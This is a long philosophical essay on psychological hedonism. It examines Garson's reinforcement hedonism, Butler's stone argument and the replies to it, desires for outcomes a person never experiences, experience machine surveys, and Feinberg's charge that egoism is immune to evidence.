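In one version of his experiment, a rat drinks sugar water, and some hours later the experimenter makes it nauseous. The rat's body now associates sugar water with sickness, so the next mouthful will make it feel ill at once. But the rat doesn't know this yet, so when it gets the chance, it goes after the sugar water just as it did before. It stops wanting the sugar water only after it tastes some again and immediately feels sick, so the association alone did not change its goal.

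Garson takes this to show how pleasure and pain can control a desire without being part of its content. The rat wanted sugar water, and nausea removed that desire, although avoiding nausea was not part of what the rat wanted.

However, an inferential hedonist can explain the same behaviour. On her account, the rat pursued the sugar water because it expected the drink to be pleasant. It had no reason to change its mind until the second tasting, when it found out that the drink was now horrible. Garson accepts this point, which he owes to the philosopher Chandra Sripada. He replies that Dickinson's theory supports at least one of the two kinds of hedonism, so if there are independent grounds for rejecting inferential hedonism, the support goes to reinforcement hedonism. (His main grounds are an evolutionary argument about parental care, which he accepts against inferential hedonism only.)

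That reply leaves out a third possibility, that pleasure and pain are two of several things that strengthen or weaken desires. Someone who held this view would also expect the rat to stop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bad feelings can destroy a desire, but not that only feelings can.

### Conditioning and reward centres

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two philosophers who used psychology and neuroscience to argue for a stronger view than Garson's. In 1964 Michael Slote drew on behaviourist theories of learning like those B. F. Skinner championed. According to these theories, people start with a few unlearned and basically selfish drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and acquire every other motive through reinforcement. The acquired motives always depend on the original drives, so a desire to help others disappears if it stops leading to food, drink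 or other primary rewards. Slote inferred that such a desire is merely instrumental to the selfish ones.

The theories themselves now look doubtful, since psychologists have largely abandoned strict behaviourism and some kindness in children seems to develop without conditioning. Slote himself claimed only "at least some reason" to think that the theory might be true, and he appears to have rejected egoism later. But Slote's argument would fail even if the theories were right. An instrumental desire disappears when the person stops believing that it serves her other ends, whereas the desires in Slote's argument disappear when the rewards stop, whatever she believes. A reinforcement hedonist expects this too, so the argument fails in the same way as the one from children's upbringing. Slote's primary drives are also not desires for pleasure. Hunger is a drive to eat, and a theory that traced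 every motive back to hunger and thirst would at best support some form of egoism.

Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that all motivation depends on reward events inside the brain, and that people ultimately desire these events because they find them intrinsically satisfying. Her evidence came mostly from rats, and suggested that the brain's reward centre, which drives motivation, is the same as its pleasure centre. She called the idea "highly speculative". Even if the two centres were the same, this would show only that pleasure drives behaviour, which Moore was prepared to grant. Inferential hedonism also requires that people want the reward event itself, and finding the cause of a desire in the brain does not show what the desire is for.

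Later work also suggests that the brain's reward and pleasure centres are distinct. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that wanting depends on a dopamine pathway and liking on opioid and endocannabinoid receptors, and that they could separate the two by manipulating rats' brains. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder took this to show that the reward centre can indirectly activate the pleasure centre but is not itself a pleasure centre. Wanting and liking may also separate in people, since some patients who abuse L-DOPA, a medicine for Parkinson's disease, compulsively want more of it without greatly enjoying it. This is a difficulty for inferential hedonism, but Garson points out that it does not refute the view, which is about the pleasure people expect. Garson, who asked Berridge, knew of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something while believing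 that it would bring no pleasure at all.

### Objections to reinforcement hedonism

One objection is that Garson's view isn't hedonism. He answers that hedonists have always felt that pleasure is somehow "behind" all our motives, and that what matters is dependence: a desire disappears if it loses its link to pleasure. Dependence alone isn't quite enough, since all our desires would also disappear if the brain ran out of oxygen, and nobody thinks oxygen is behind our motives in any interesting sense. Garson can say that pleasure, unlike oxygen, determines which desires persist and which disappear. This makes his view a substantial one about motivation, but not psychological hedonism as defined here, which concerns what ultimate desires are for. If Garson is right, Nadia may care about Tom for his own sake, which is what Bentham's critics wanted to say.

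Another worry is that reinforcement hedonism is trivial, because "pleasure" might come to mean whatever reinforces desires. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick noticed the same danger in the traditional view. If "pleasant" means only what attracts the will, then "we desire what is pleasant" is a tautology. Garson concedes that the worry has some merit, since he has no precise definition of pleasure and expects neuroscience to supply one. But the view is not empty, because brain research could refute it. Garson says it would be false if a single brain process caused both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, and neither affected the other. Pleasure would then accompany reinforcement without producing it. Some people already believe this of dopamine, though Garson does not think the evidence is decisive.

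Garson thinks the strongest objection is that pleasure may reinforce some ultimate desires without being the only thing that does. Berridge, for example, suspects that in addiction repeated use sensitises the dopamine system, so that people keep wanting the drug long after the pleasure has faded. Garson admits that he has no argument against other mechanisms and calls the question empirical. He adds that traditional hedonists should welcome his view anyway, since it keeps their main intuition and avoids the problems of inferential hedonism. That may be a reason for hedonists to like the view, but it is not evidence that it is true. If pleasure is not the only reinforcer, reinforcement hedonism claims just that pleasure helps to sustain some desires, which hardly anyone would deny.

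Garson's view could be tested by looking for desires that persist without pleasure. Suppose that Tom develops dementia and no longer recognizes Nadia, and that every visit upsets her. Five years later, she still wants him to be comfortable. Garson would have to find a pleasure that keeps this desire going, perhaps the pleasure of imagining Tom at ease. If Nadia had no such pleasure, his view would be false, even if happier visits had originally strengthened her desire.

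## Butler's objection that pleasure presupposes desires for other things

A reinforcement hedonist can accept that Nadia wants Tom to get well for his own sake. Joseph Butler thought everyone should accept it, because much of the pleasure that hedonists talk about would not exist unless people already wanted things other than pleasure. He made the argument in 1726, in the eleventh of his published sermons, and many philosophers have regarded it as the classic refutation of hedonism.

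Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections" such as hunger, curiosity, ambition, revenge and love of a friend. Self-love seeks external things only as means to happiness, while a particular affection aims at the thing itself. By "external" he means anything other than one's own enjoyment, so even sleep is an external thing, as Tilley (2018) points out in *Butler's Stone*. Butler then tries to prove that the particular affections aim at external things. He argues that if we had no more appetite for one thing than another, we would get no more "enjoyment or delight" from eating food than from swallowing a stone.

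We can set the argument out as follows.

1. People get pleasure from some things and not from others. They enjoy eating food, for instance, but not swallowing stones.
2. People cannot get pleasure from a thing unless they already desire it.
3. So people who get pleasure from food already desire food, as distinct from the pleasure of eating it.
4. So some desires are for things other than one's own pleasure.

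### What Butler was attacking

Butler wanted to persuade people who prized self-interest that benevolence is no more at odds with it than ambition or revenge is. In the preface of 1729, he complains of "a strange affectation in many people of explaining away all particular affections" and of treating the whole of life as an exercise of self-love. He names the Epicureans, Hobbes, and the author of the *Maximes*, the French moralist La Rochefoucauld. Torquatus, who speaks for the Epicureans in one of Cicero's dialogues, had explained the desire for praise as a desire for safety, and La Rochefoucauld had traced curiosity to interest or pride. Butler thought such writers ended up calling actions self-interested even when they were obviously against the person's own interest, as when a man ruins himself to harm an enemy.

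A man who ruins himself for revenge is a counterexample only to the form of hedonism that says people always pursue their own greatest happiness. According to the *Methods of Ethics*, Butler used "self-love" to mean a desire for one's own pleasure in general, and for as much of it as possible. Stewart (1992), in *Butler's Argument Against Psychological Hedonism*, notes that Butler sometimes meant only a desire for some pleasure or other. The vengeful man is not pursuing the greatest happiness available to him, but he may still be pursuing immediate pleasure, which is all that a weaker form of hedonism requires.

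Some scholars doubt that Butler was attacking hedonism in its modern sense. H. M. Zellner argued in 1999 that his target was a cruder view. Nilsson (2013) agrees in *Butler's Stone and Ultimate Psychological Hedonism* and calls that view reductive hedonism. An ordinary hedonist accepts that a man can want a new watch, though only as a means to pleasure. A reductive hedonist holds that his apparent desire for the watch is really a desire for the pleasure he connects with owning it. Butler's phrase about "explaining away" the affections fits this interpretation. Zellner adds that Hobbes and La Rochefoucauld sometimes wrote as if they were reductive hedonists, though he finds it hard to name anyone who clearly endorsed the view in print.

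### Whether pleasure needs a prior desire

Sidgwick complained in the *Methods of Ethics* that Butler "has certainly over-stated his case". He found that many of his pleasures, especially those of sight, hearing and smell, had no noticeable connection to anything he had wanted beforehand. For example, a woman walking home can be delighted by the smell of jasmine without having wanted to smell it.

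Unforeseen good news is a less clear counterexample. Suppose the woman gets home to a letter saying that an old school friend, whom she has not thought of for years, has had a baby. She wasn't hoping for this, but she is glad. A defender of Butler can say that she has wished her friend well all along and would not have been glad otherwise. This reply doesn't work for the jasmine. One could credit her with a standing desire for pleasant smells, but that is a desire for a kind of pleasure, which is just what the hedonist thinks she has. She was always apt to enjoy jasmine, which may be all that Butler meant by a "prior suitableness" between a passion and its object, but being apt to enjoy something is not the same as desiring it.

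Even Butler's example of eating food and swallowing a stone does not support his claim very well. A child who has had plenty of lunch may still enjoy a spoonful of honey because of how it tastes, and swallowing a stone hurts the throat whatever one wants.

Stewart suggests that unexpected pleasures are irrelevant, since hedonism is a theory of motivation and a pleasure nobody foresaw can't have motivated anybody. That is right about the first evening. But the next day the woman may walk home by the same street to smell the jasmine again, and this new motive began with a pleasure that no desire preceded. Sidgwick saw that hedonists could use such cases. He thought it quite conceivable that all our primary desires were for pleasures like these, although he believed from his own experience that they were not.

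Pain raises another difficulty for Butler's argument, since he admitted that people without any particular affections could still want to avoid pain. The philosopher J. L. Mackie asked why people can't feel pleasure without first wanting anything, if they can feel pain that way.

However, Butler needs to claim only that some pleasures depend on an earlier desire, since a single exception would refute hedonism. Tilley's version of the premise is that we sometimes get pleasure from a thing because we wanted it, and would not have got the pleasure otherwise. In a convincing example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a runner who comes second in a race will be happy if she wanted to finish in the top three, but disappointed if she cared only about winning. The result is the same in both cases, so her happiness seems to depend on what she wanted.

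### Whether the desire could still be a means to pleasure

Sober (1992) objects that even if the runner's pleasure depends on an earlier desire to finish in the top three, she may have had that desire only for the sake of pleasure. He calls Butler's argument "Butler's stone". Its premises describe what people want but not why they want it, which is what hedonism tries to explain. A hedonist can therefore accept that some desires are for things other than pleasure, as long as none of those desires is ultimate.

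Sober and David Sloan Wilson illustrated the objection in 1998 with two causal chains. On Butler's account, a desire for food leads to eating, which leads to pleasure:

Desire for food → Eating → Pleasure

The hedonist adds a link at the start:

Ultimate desire for pleasure → Desire for food → Eating → Pleasure

The longer chain includes everything in the shorter one, so in both, the desire for food comes before the pleasure and is necessary for it. Butler's premises therefore fit both. Butler may be right that the pleasure itself comes after the desire, but a hedonist needs only an *expectation* of pleasure to come before it.

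Suppose a runner, Ruth, trains for a top-three place, comes second, and is happy because she got what she wanted. A pluralist can say that she wanted the place for its own sake. A hedonist can say that she wanted it because she wanted to feel proud of herself and believed that it would make her proud. Both can also explain why she would have been disappointed if she had cared only about winning. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know something else, such as whether she would still have wanted the place if she had believed that it would give her no pleasure.

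Butler's defenders could rule out the hedonist's explanation by strengthening the premise to say that Ruth would not have been pleased unless she had an *ultimate* desire for a top-three place. This would imply that hedonism is false, but only because the premise already asserts that someone has an ultimate desire for something other than her own pleasure. Hedonists would reject the premise for the same reason they reject the conclusion.

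The stronger premise is also doubtful as a general claim about pleasure. Someone who wants to catch a train only as a means of getting to work can still be pleased to reach the platform in time. If people can get pleasure from satisfying instrumental desires, we cannot infer from their pleasure which of their desires are ultimate.

One might instead doubt that people first want pleasure and then want other things as a means to it. *Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a handout for a course in moral psychology, points out that someone who is offered cake seems to want the cake without first wanting the pleasure of eating it, although a user of LSD might want the experience before wanting the drug. But the desire for pleasure need not arise just before the desire for cake. It may be there all the time, like a pedestrian's desire to stay alive, which explains why he looks before crossing the road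 even if he isn't thinking about death. The handout suggests a different reply, that the person offered cake wants it because he once enjoyed some. That reply is weaker, since a past pleasure can explain why he wants cake without being what he wants.

### Kames on the expectation of pleasure

In 1751 the Scottish judge Henry Home, Lord Kames, published a version of Butler's argument that, if it worked, would remove the hedonist's extra link. Kames argued that the prospect of gratification from a benevolent deed must come from the desire to do the deed, since without that desire the deed would not gratify me, and I would have no gratification to look forward to. If so, the prospect of gratification cannot give rise to the desire.

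The problem is that people can expect a pleasure before they have the desire on which it depends. Suppose Martin has just moved to a new town and doesn't care whether its football team wins. His neighbours tell him how much they enjoy following the team, and he remembers enjoying the same thing where he used to live. He can therefore expect to enjoy the team's victories before he wants the team to win, although he won't enjoy them unless he comes to want them. He may even start going to matches because he expects this pleasure. Tilley notes more generally that we may expect pleasure from something we don't yet want because someone we trust recommends it or it resembles things we have enjoyed.

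Tilley considers a way to repair the argument but rejects it. Perhaps we can expect pleasure from something before we desire it, but cannot have strong evidence that it will please us, because we still lack the desire that would make it pleasant. If some of our expectations are based on strong evidence from the start, the desire must already have been there, so the expectation did not produce it. Tilley replies that we can have strong evidence before we have the desire. If Martin has enjoyed following the local team in every town he has lived in, he has strong evidence that he will enjoy it in this one. His present indifference is not evidence against this, because expecting to enjoy it will probably soon make him care.

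A hedonist may still be wrong about Martin. Martin may start following the team for fun and later want it to win for its own sake, as Mill's miser came to want money. But Kames's argument about the order of desire and expectation would not settle whether this has happened.

### Hume and Feinberg on benevolence

David Hume restated Butler's argument in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, without giving him credit, as Stewart notes. People seek food, fame, power and revenge directly, Hume wrote, and enjoyment follows when they get them. He suggested that benevolence may work the same way. If we naturally desire another person's happiness, that happiness becomes a good for us too, and we then pursue it both out of benevolence and for our own enjoyment.

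As Nilsson observes, Hume's comparison of kindness with revenge adds something to Butler, who had simply asserted that people desire the well-being of others, among other things. It also explains how pleasure can become a second motive for kindness without having been the original one. The comparison should persuade someone who accepts that people want revenge for its own sake but doubts that they could want a friend's happiness in that way, though not a hedonist, who thinks that people want revenge, too, only for pleasure.

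Stephen Darwall conceded that the stone argument was inconclusive but thought that Butler had a better one in his first sermon. There Butler lists desires, such as the desire for revenge or for other people's esteem, that do not seem to be desires for one's own states of mind. Stewart replies that an egoist can say people ultimately want the pleasure of knowing that others esteem them, or relief from their displeasure at an unpunished wrong.

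Feinberg applied Butler's idea to the pleasures of helping. If people feel good after helping someone, this often seems to be because they wanted that person to be better off, so the pleasure that egoists like to cite as evidence appears to count against egoism. But Feinberg's argument has the same gap that Sober found in Butler's, since people might have wanted the person to be better off only in order to feel good.

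The story of Lincoln is even less favourable to Butler, because Lincoln said he acted to avoid unease, and Butler admitted that people could want to avoid pain even without particular affections. Feinberg's view that Lincoln felt uneasy because he already cared about the sow is a natural explanation, but a hedonist can offer another. Perhaps it simply pains us when another creature seems to suffer, which would make Lincoln's unease one of Bentham's pains of benevolence. If so, the squealing could have upset Lincoln without his first having any desire about the animals.

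### Whether Butler refuted reductive hedonism

If Butler's target was reductive hedonism, Sober's objection doesn't apply, because Butler would only need to show that people desire food at all. Zellner and Nilsson think he did show this. C. D. Broad may also have read Butler this way, since he described Butler's task as showing that particular impulses "cannot be reduced to self-love". This reading would help explain why Broad thought Butler's victory so complete.

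Tilley argues that Butler's argument begs the question even against reductive hedonism. A reductive hedonist thinks when we talk about wanting food, we loosely mean wanting the pleasure we connect with it. She will therefore take Butler to mean that eating pleases people because it satisfies an earlier desire for that pleasure. On that reading, it does not follow that anyone wants the food itself. Butler could insist that he means a desire for the food, but then his premise assumes what she denies. Tilley accepts that most people would take the premise literally, so the argument might keep them from becoming reductive hedonists.

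Nilsson uses Butler's criticism of reductive hedonism as a step towards a different argument against ordinary hedonism. A hedonist can easily explain why employees want their boss to be happy, since a happy boss may treat them better. Once they want him to be happy, they will also be pleased when he is. But some people want another person to be happy without expecting any such external benefit. The hedonist can still point to the pleasure of seeing the person happy, but if that pleasure comes from satisfying the desire, it is harder to explain why they had the desire to begin with.

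This is similar to Kames's argument but more modest, since Nilsson claims only that such desires are hard for a hedonist to explain. Martin's case shows that an explanation is possible, because people can take up an interest in something for the pleasure of caring about it. But it seems unlikely that many people came to care about a sister or a friend by predicting that they would enjoy it. A hedonist would do better to appeal to sympathetic pain, as with Lincoln, and would then have to show that the pain comes before any concern for the other person.

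### Tilley's use of the argument

People normally get pleasure when they satisfy their desires, as when Anna is relieved that her sister's operation went well. Tilley thinks Butler's premise is valuable because it undermines the argument that people must therefore ultimately want pleasure.

Hedonists can explain why people normally get pleasure from satisfying their desires by saying that people want only what they expect to enjoy and are good at predicting what they will enjoy. If people predicted badly, they would often get what they wanted and feel nothing. But Butler's premise suggests instead that at least some of these pleasures occur because people have satisfied a desire. Anna is relieved because she wanted her sister to be well and her sister is well. Her motive for wanting this is a cause of her relief in some broad sense, but Tilley remarks that the Big Bang is too. We can explain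 her relief without saying whether her desire was ultimate.

Tilley therefore prefers a mixed explanation. Sometimes people want pleasure, correctly believe that a certain thing will provide it, and get the thing for that reason. In most other cases, they enjoy getting the thing because they wanted it. This leaves open where that desire came from, so it is compatible with hedonism but does not support it.

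Tilley's objection depends on the weaker version of Butler's premise, that *some* pleasures occur because people satisfy an earlier desire. He doesn't defend this premise, but hedonists have little reason to reject it, since they themselves say Ruth was happy because she got the place she wanted. If they accept the premise, they need other evidence that she wanted the place only to be happy.

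## Desires for outcomes one will never experience

Ruth was there to enjoy her second place, but people also want things to happen after they die or out of their sight, and they give up money, comfort and sometimes their lives for these things. This suggests a more direct argument against hedonism than Butler's.

1. Some people want, and make sacrifices for, outcomes that they know they will never experience.
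2. Nobody can want such an outcome for the pleasure of experiencing it.
3. So some people want some outcomes for another reason.

The conclusion does not refute hedonism, because arranging for an outcome may bring pleasure even if the outcome itself never does. Hedonists usually reply that people in these cases are seeking immediate comfort or relief from present distress. This reply commits them to different claims in different cases.

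### Life insurance, a soldier and a tea party

Daniel pays forty pounds a month for life insurance so that his daughter can finish her education if he dies. He will not be alive to see the insurer pay. A hedonist says that he is paying for benefits he gets while he is alive, since he worries less and likes to think of himself as a good father. That is quite plausible, because forty pounds a month is a modest price for peace of mind.

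If Daniel buys life insurance only for peace of mind, a worthless policy would serve him just as well as long as he never found out, and he should prefer it if it cost less. In fact, he checks that the insurer is sound before he signs. The hedonist can say that he checks because doubts would keep him awake, and this may also be true. Nobody can take comfort in a policy he knows is worthless, so in ordinary life Daniel never has to choose between peace of mind and a sound policy, which is the choice that would show what he wants.

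A soldier who accepts a painful death to save his comrades, and who does not believe in an afterlife, has very little time left to enjoy anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that, despite himself, he really did believe in a joyful afterlife, but this contradicts the description of the case. Explaining his choice by a half-second's pleasure in his own heroism is no better, since that pleasure would have to outweigh the pain of dying and every pleasure he might have had in the next fifty years.

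A hedonist would do better to say that the soldier could not have lived with himself. He must then have expected guilt to make the rest of his life worse than no life at all. Some survivors do suffer terribly, but it is a lot to assume that everyone who has made this choice expected to. If the soldier had no time to think, the hedonist can say that the horror of the moment drove him. But then the soldier was not weighing his future pleasures and pains, and we would still need to know why he ended the horror by dying when he could have run away.

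Most of the usual hedonist explanations don't apply to Bernard Williams's example of a man who provides in his will for a chimpanzees' tea party in a cathedral. Nobody will admire him for it, he would feel no guilt if the party never took place, and he is not sharing the pain of any suffering creature. The hedonist can still say that the man enjoys looking forward to the scene. But he could picture it without paying a solicitor, so the hedonist has to add that the picture pleases him only if he believes the party will happen. The natural explanation for this condition is that he wants the party, though a hedonist might call it a quirk, like enjoying the smell of petrol.

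Williams made this man up, so the example shows only that we can make sense of a desire that aims at nobody's pleasure. Hedonism is a claim about actual people. A real person who leaves money for the upkeep of a church he seldom visited may have such a desire.

### A choice between a child's life and a happy belief

In each of these cases, the hedonist says that people want to believe that something will happen and don't otherwise care whether it does. To test this, we need a choice between having the belief without the outcome and having the outcome without the belief, like Anna's choice between a false report that her sister has recovered and a real recovery that Anna would believe had not happened.

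*Altruism and hedonism* describes a parent who will never again see their only child, who has moved to Australia. The child may live and send postcards, he may die while someone arranges for postcards to keep arriving, or he may die and the parent may hear of it. In none of these cases does the child do well while the parent suffers, so the child's good never conflicts with the parent's pleasure. Suppose instead that Maria has to choose between two futures for her son Luca.

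- Luca has a long and happy life abroad, but Maria receives convincing news that he has died, and she grieves for him for decades.
- Luca dies miserably within a year, but forged postcards keep arriving, and Maria is happy for him for the rest of her life.

As soon as Maria has chosen, a drug erases her memory of the choice, so she will feel neither guilt nor pride about it. If she ultimately wants only her own pleasure, she should choose the postcards. If she also wants Luca to live for his own sake, she may choose the grief. Most parents would probably choose the grief, and hedonism is false if even one of them would do so for the child's sake.

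The same handout has a case with lower stakes. One partner would give you wonderful experiences, rated at 100, while cheating on you without your ever suspecting. Another would give you experiences rated at 80 and never cheat. If you choose the faithful partner, you give up a fifth of the pleasure for fidelity you could not detect. You may want this for your own sake, since many people think being deceived makes a life worse, so the choice would count against hedonism but not necessarily against egoism.

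People do not always prefer the truth. In a third case, a patient with a terminal disease can remain unaware of it and die in his sleep some weeks later, or learn the truth and spend those weeks in fear and agony. Many people would choose not to know. Pluralists can accept this, because they agree that people want to avoid pain.

### The feelings of the person choosing

The reply that Sober and Wilson developed for the experience machine applies equally to Maria, despite the drug. Whatever she forgets afterwards, she has feelings while she is deciding. She is horrified when she considers the postcards and imagines Luca dying, and relieved when she considers the other future and imagines him thriving. According to the reply, she chooses the future that is less painful to contemplate, so her choice is compatible with hedonism.

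*Altruism and hedonism* says Sober and Wilson concede the objection that people often put up with something unpleasant for the sake of later satisfaction. If they can do that, Maria could bear a few minutes of horror to avoid decades of grief. The hedonist has to say that she can't bring herself to face the immediate horror. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that some people do avoid the dentist although going would benefit them, and that others never get over their fear of flying although they would love to see another continent. But such people often admit that they are being foolish, and may be grateful to a friend who makes them go, whereas Maria would not be grateful to a friend who made her choose the postcards.

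A further problem arises if she chooses by pressing one of two buttons, either of which instantly erases her memory. Both buttons would end her horror at the same moment, so she can't be choosing one over the other to end it. The hedonist can still say that the thought of Luca alive attracts her and the thought of Luca dead repels her. But she is trying to get a long life for Luca, and the appeal of a thought is not a pleasure that she is trying to get. With this reply, the hedonist keeps the claim that people's feelings at the time determine what they choose, but gives up the claim that they ultimately want only pleasure.

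Sober and Wilson are right that Maria's choice would not refute every theory that might be called hedonism, but it would refute the one defined here if people really would choose as she does. A hedonist can doubt that they would, since her choice is imaginary and loving parents are expected to say they would choose the grief. In the surveys described below, researchers asked several hundred people about a related choice, though not Maria's own.

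### The experience machine as evidence about motives

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In this version, users come out every two years. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick asked whether you would enter the machine for the rest of your life. You would not remember entering it, and trustworthy beings from another galaxy would offer machines to everybody, so nobody would need you to stay behind and help. He thought most people would refuse.

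Philosophers have mainly used the experience machine against hedonism about well-being. That argument depends on inferring, from the fact that people want to live in contact with reality, that doing so is good for them. This inference is hard to justify, because most people also want wealth, and it does not follow that anything is wrong with someone who doesn't. The argument against psychological hedonism does not need this inference. Someone who understands the offer and still turns down a life with more pleasure for one with less seems to want something besides pleasure.

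The two arguments also need different evidence. If a large majority refused the machine, that would support an argument about what is good for people in general, whereas a single refusal is enough to refute psychological hedonism if it comes from an ultimate desire for something other than pleasure. But even a thousand refusals from people who thought the machine would break down would not be evidence against psychological hedonism, because someone who wanted only pleasure would also refuse for that reason.

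In 2000 Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism about well-being against the experience machine argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the desire for pleasure is central to human motivation and that pleasure determines how all our desires form. If so, even the wish to stay in the real world comes from a concern for pleasure, and is not good evidence that reality has value of its own. The encyclopedia's objection is that this defence assumes psychological hedonism, to which the machine seems to be a counterexample. Lemos (2004) replies to Silverstein and to Sober and Wilson in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, and concludes that the thought experiment is still a good argument against psychological hedonism. He also judges Sober and Wilson's own evolutionary argument against hedonism too weak to support its conclusion.

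Lemos's conclusion seems right about Silverstein's account. Even if pleasure shapes how desires form, someone who refuses the experience machine because she wants real friends may want them for their own sake, as Mill's miser wants money. Silverstein's account might still cast doubt on whether reality is good for her, but it would not show that she wants real friends only for the pleasure.

### Surveys, disbelief and status quo bias

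Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the philosopher Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine to 79 people, and only 16 per cent of them would plug in. Some of the refusals are poor evidence against hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused seemed to reject something that the story stipulates, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Another 10 per cent seemed to add features that Nozick never intended, and 9 per cent gave reasons that fit hedonism, such as that coming out every two years would be depressing. Even if these groups did not overlap, about thirty of the 66 refusals would remain.

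People may also doubt Nozick's experience machine without saying so. *Altruism and hedonism* suggests that we already know some bad experience machines, such as drugs that make people feel good for a while and then much worse. If experience has taught people to distrust easy gratification, they may instinctively reject Nozick's machine and invent reasons afterwards.

Some answers that are no use in the argument about well-being are useful for the question about motives. When Guido Löhr put versions of the scenario to philosophers in 2018, one who chose reality wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The encyclopedia treats this as a failure to follow the instructions, because the question was about the person's own good. But a hedonist about motives has to explain why someone would give up a lifetime of pleasure for a husband and son she would not miss. The hedonist can still appeal to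 the distress she feels now, but that reply faces the same difficulties as in Maria's case.

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested for it by reversing the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes his version, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. When participants were told nothing about their real life, 54 per cent chose reality. When they were told they were really a millionaire in Monaco, 50 per cent did, and when they were told they were really in a maximum security prison, 13 per cent did.

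Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, notes that De Brigard had 24 students per version, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. The 13 per cent who chose prison are sometimes cited as showing how strong status quo bias is, but most people would rather stay out of prison, whatever their bias. Those roughly three students are more interesting because, if they meant it, they wanted something other than a pleasant life. The choice of the millionaire's life in Monaco is less informative, since someone who wanted only pleasure might also choose it.

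Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and has had nearly all his best experiences there. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent said that Boris should choose the machine, about 40 points more than for Nozick's original scenario. Weijers attributes only 12 of these points to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to asking about a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions from the story. He also asked what would be best *for Boris*, and people's opinions about what is best for a stranger are only indirect evidence of what they want for themselves.

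The same limitation applies to Rowland's study, which changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy severely criticises the study for not letting participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most said reality mattered in itself. Indifferent participants would also have split about evenly between the options.

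A common worry about such comparisons between equally pleasant lives is that even a convinced hedonist about well-being might choose reality in case she is wrong, since she gives up no pleasure by doing so. This worry matters less for claims about motivation, because someone who hedges in this way wants whatever is really good for her, even if it turns out not to be pleasure. That desire fits egoism but not psychological hedonism.

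Rowland also suggests why many more people stayed in De Brigard's machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco. They may value both pleasure and reality, but give pleasure more weight. A pluralist about motives can say the same, so choosing the machine in these surveys is no evidence that people want only pleasure.

Later surveys suggest that many who refuse the machine are attached to something more specific than reality in general. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people would accept the machine, while 53 per cent would accept a pill that gives pleasant experiences. Unlike the machine, the pill leaves people in the world they know. In Weijers's later surveys of Americans recruited online, 42 per cent of 140 people thought that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for themselves. When he added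 that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent of 101 people thought so.

Both groups could expect to enjoy the company of enhanced versions of the people they loved, without knowing that these people were simulated, so the pleasures inside the machine were the same. The groups differed in whether their actual friends and relatives would still be outside. That should not matter to someone who wanted them only for the pleasure of their company, unless the thought of leaving them put her off. She might also have expected a lonelier life in reality once they had gone, so a hedonist can explain part of the rise.

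De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse. If he is right, the refusals show neither that people value reality nor that they want only pleasure. Someone who passes up an enormous gain in pleasure because she prefers things as they are is not obviously pursuing pleasure. The hedonist would have to show that she is avoiding the unease of change, or that the bias is a fault in how she chooses rather than something she wants.

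Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people in such studies only imagine the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, because people judge value better when calm, and the researchers were not trying to predict what anyone would do if offered a real machine. This is a fair defense of the studies as research on well-being, but psychological hedonism is a claim about what actually motivates people, so Smith's objection stands when the studies are used to test it.

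## How stretching the word pleasure makes hedonism untestable

Hedonists can find some comfort or relief to explain every case described so far, from Daniel's insurance to Maria's grief for Luca. Some of these explanations are plausible. But if hedonists can always find one, it is unclear whether anything a person did could count as evidence against hedonism.

Suppose Peter spends a wet Saturday clearing his elderly neighbour's gutters while she is in hospital. A pluralist offers this as a case of wanting another person to be all right for her own sake. A hedonist suggests that Peter was looking forward to her thanks, but he has told nobody and she will never know. The hedonist then suggests that Peter wanted to feel generous, but Peter says he felt cold and cross all day, as he had expected to. Next, the hedonist suggests that Peter would have felt guilty at home. Peter says he had already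 done plenty for her that month and would have enjoyed watching the football. The hedonist wonders whether the guilt was unconscious, and finally says that Peter must have got something out of it, or he wouldn't have done it.

Until that last remark, the hedonist's guesses about Peter could be false, even the guess about unconscious guilt, which is hard to detect. The last remark could mean that Peter expected some pleasure nobody has yet identified, and that we can infer this from his having acted. But his act is evidence of a pleasure only if people never act for anything else, which is the point in dispute. Or the remark could mean that whatever moved Peter counts as his pleasure. The hedonist is then certainly right, but he has told us nothing about Peter that we didn't know when we saw him up the ladder.

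### Feinberg's charge

Feinberg thought that egoists in general were prone to this move. In an essay he wrote for his students in 1958, he held that a person understands an empirical hypothesis only if he knows how to recognise evidence against it (summarised in Hauptli, 2013, *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"*). He suspected that egoists would let no conceivable behaviour count against their theory, giving it what he called "immunity to evidence" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If so, their claim could be true only because of how they define "selfish".

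Feinberg added that we understand "selfish" by contrast with "unselfish", as we understand "large" by contrast with "small". An egoist who calls every act selfish seems to have redefined the word to mean "motivated", so his theory amounts to the claim that all motivated acts are motivated. Even if we agreed to use the word this way, we would still need to distinguish acts done out of regard for oneself from acts done out of regard for others, so the original disagreement would remain.

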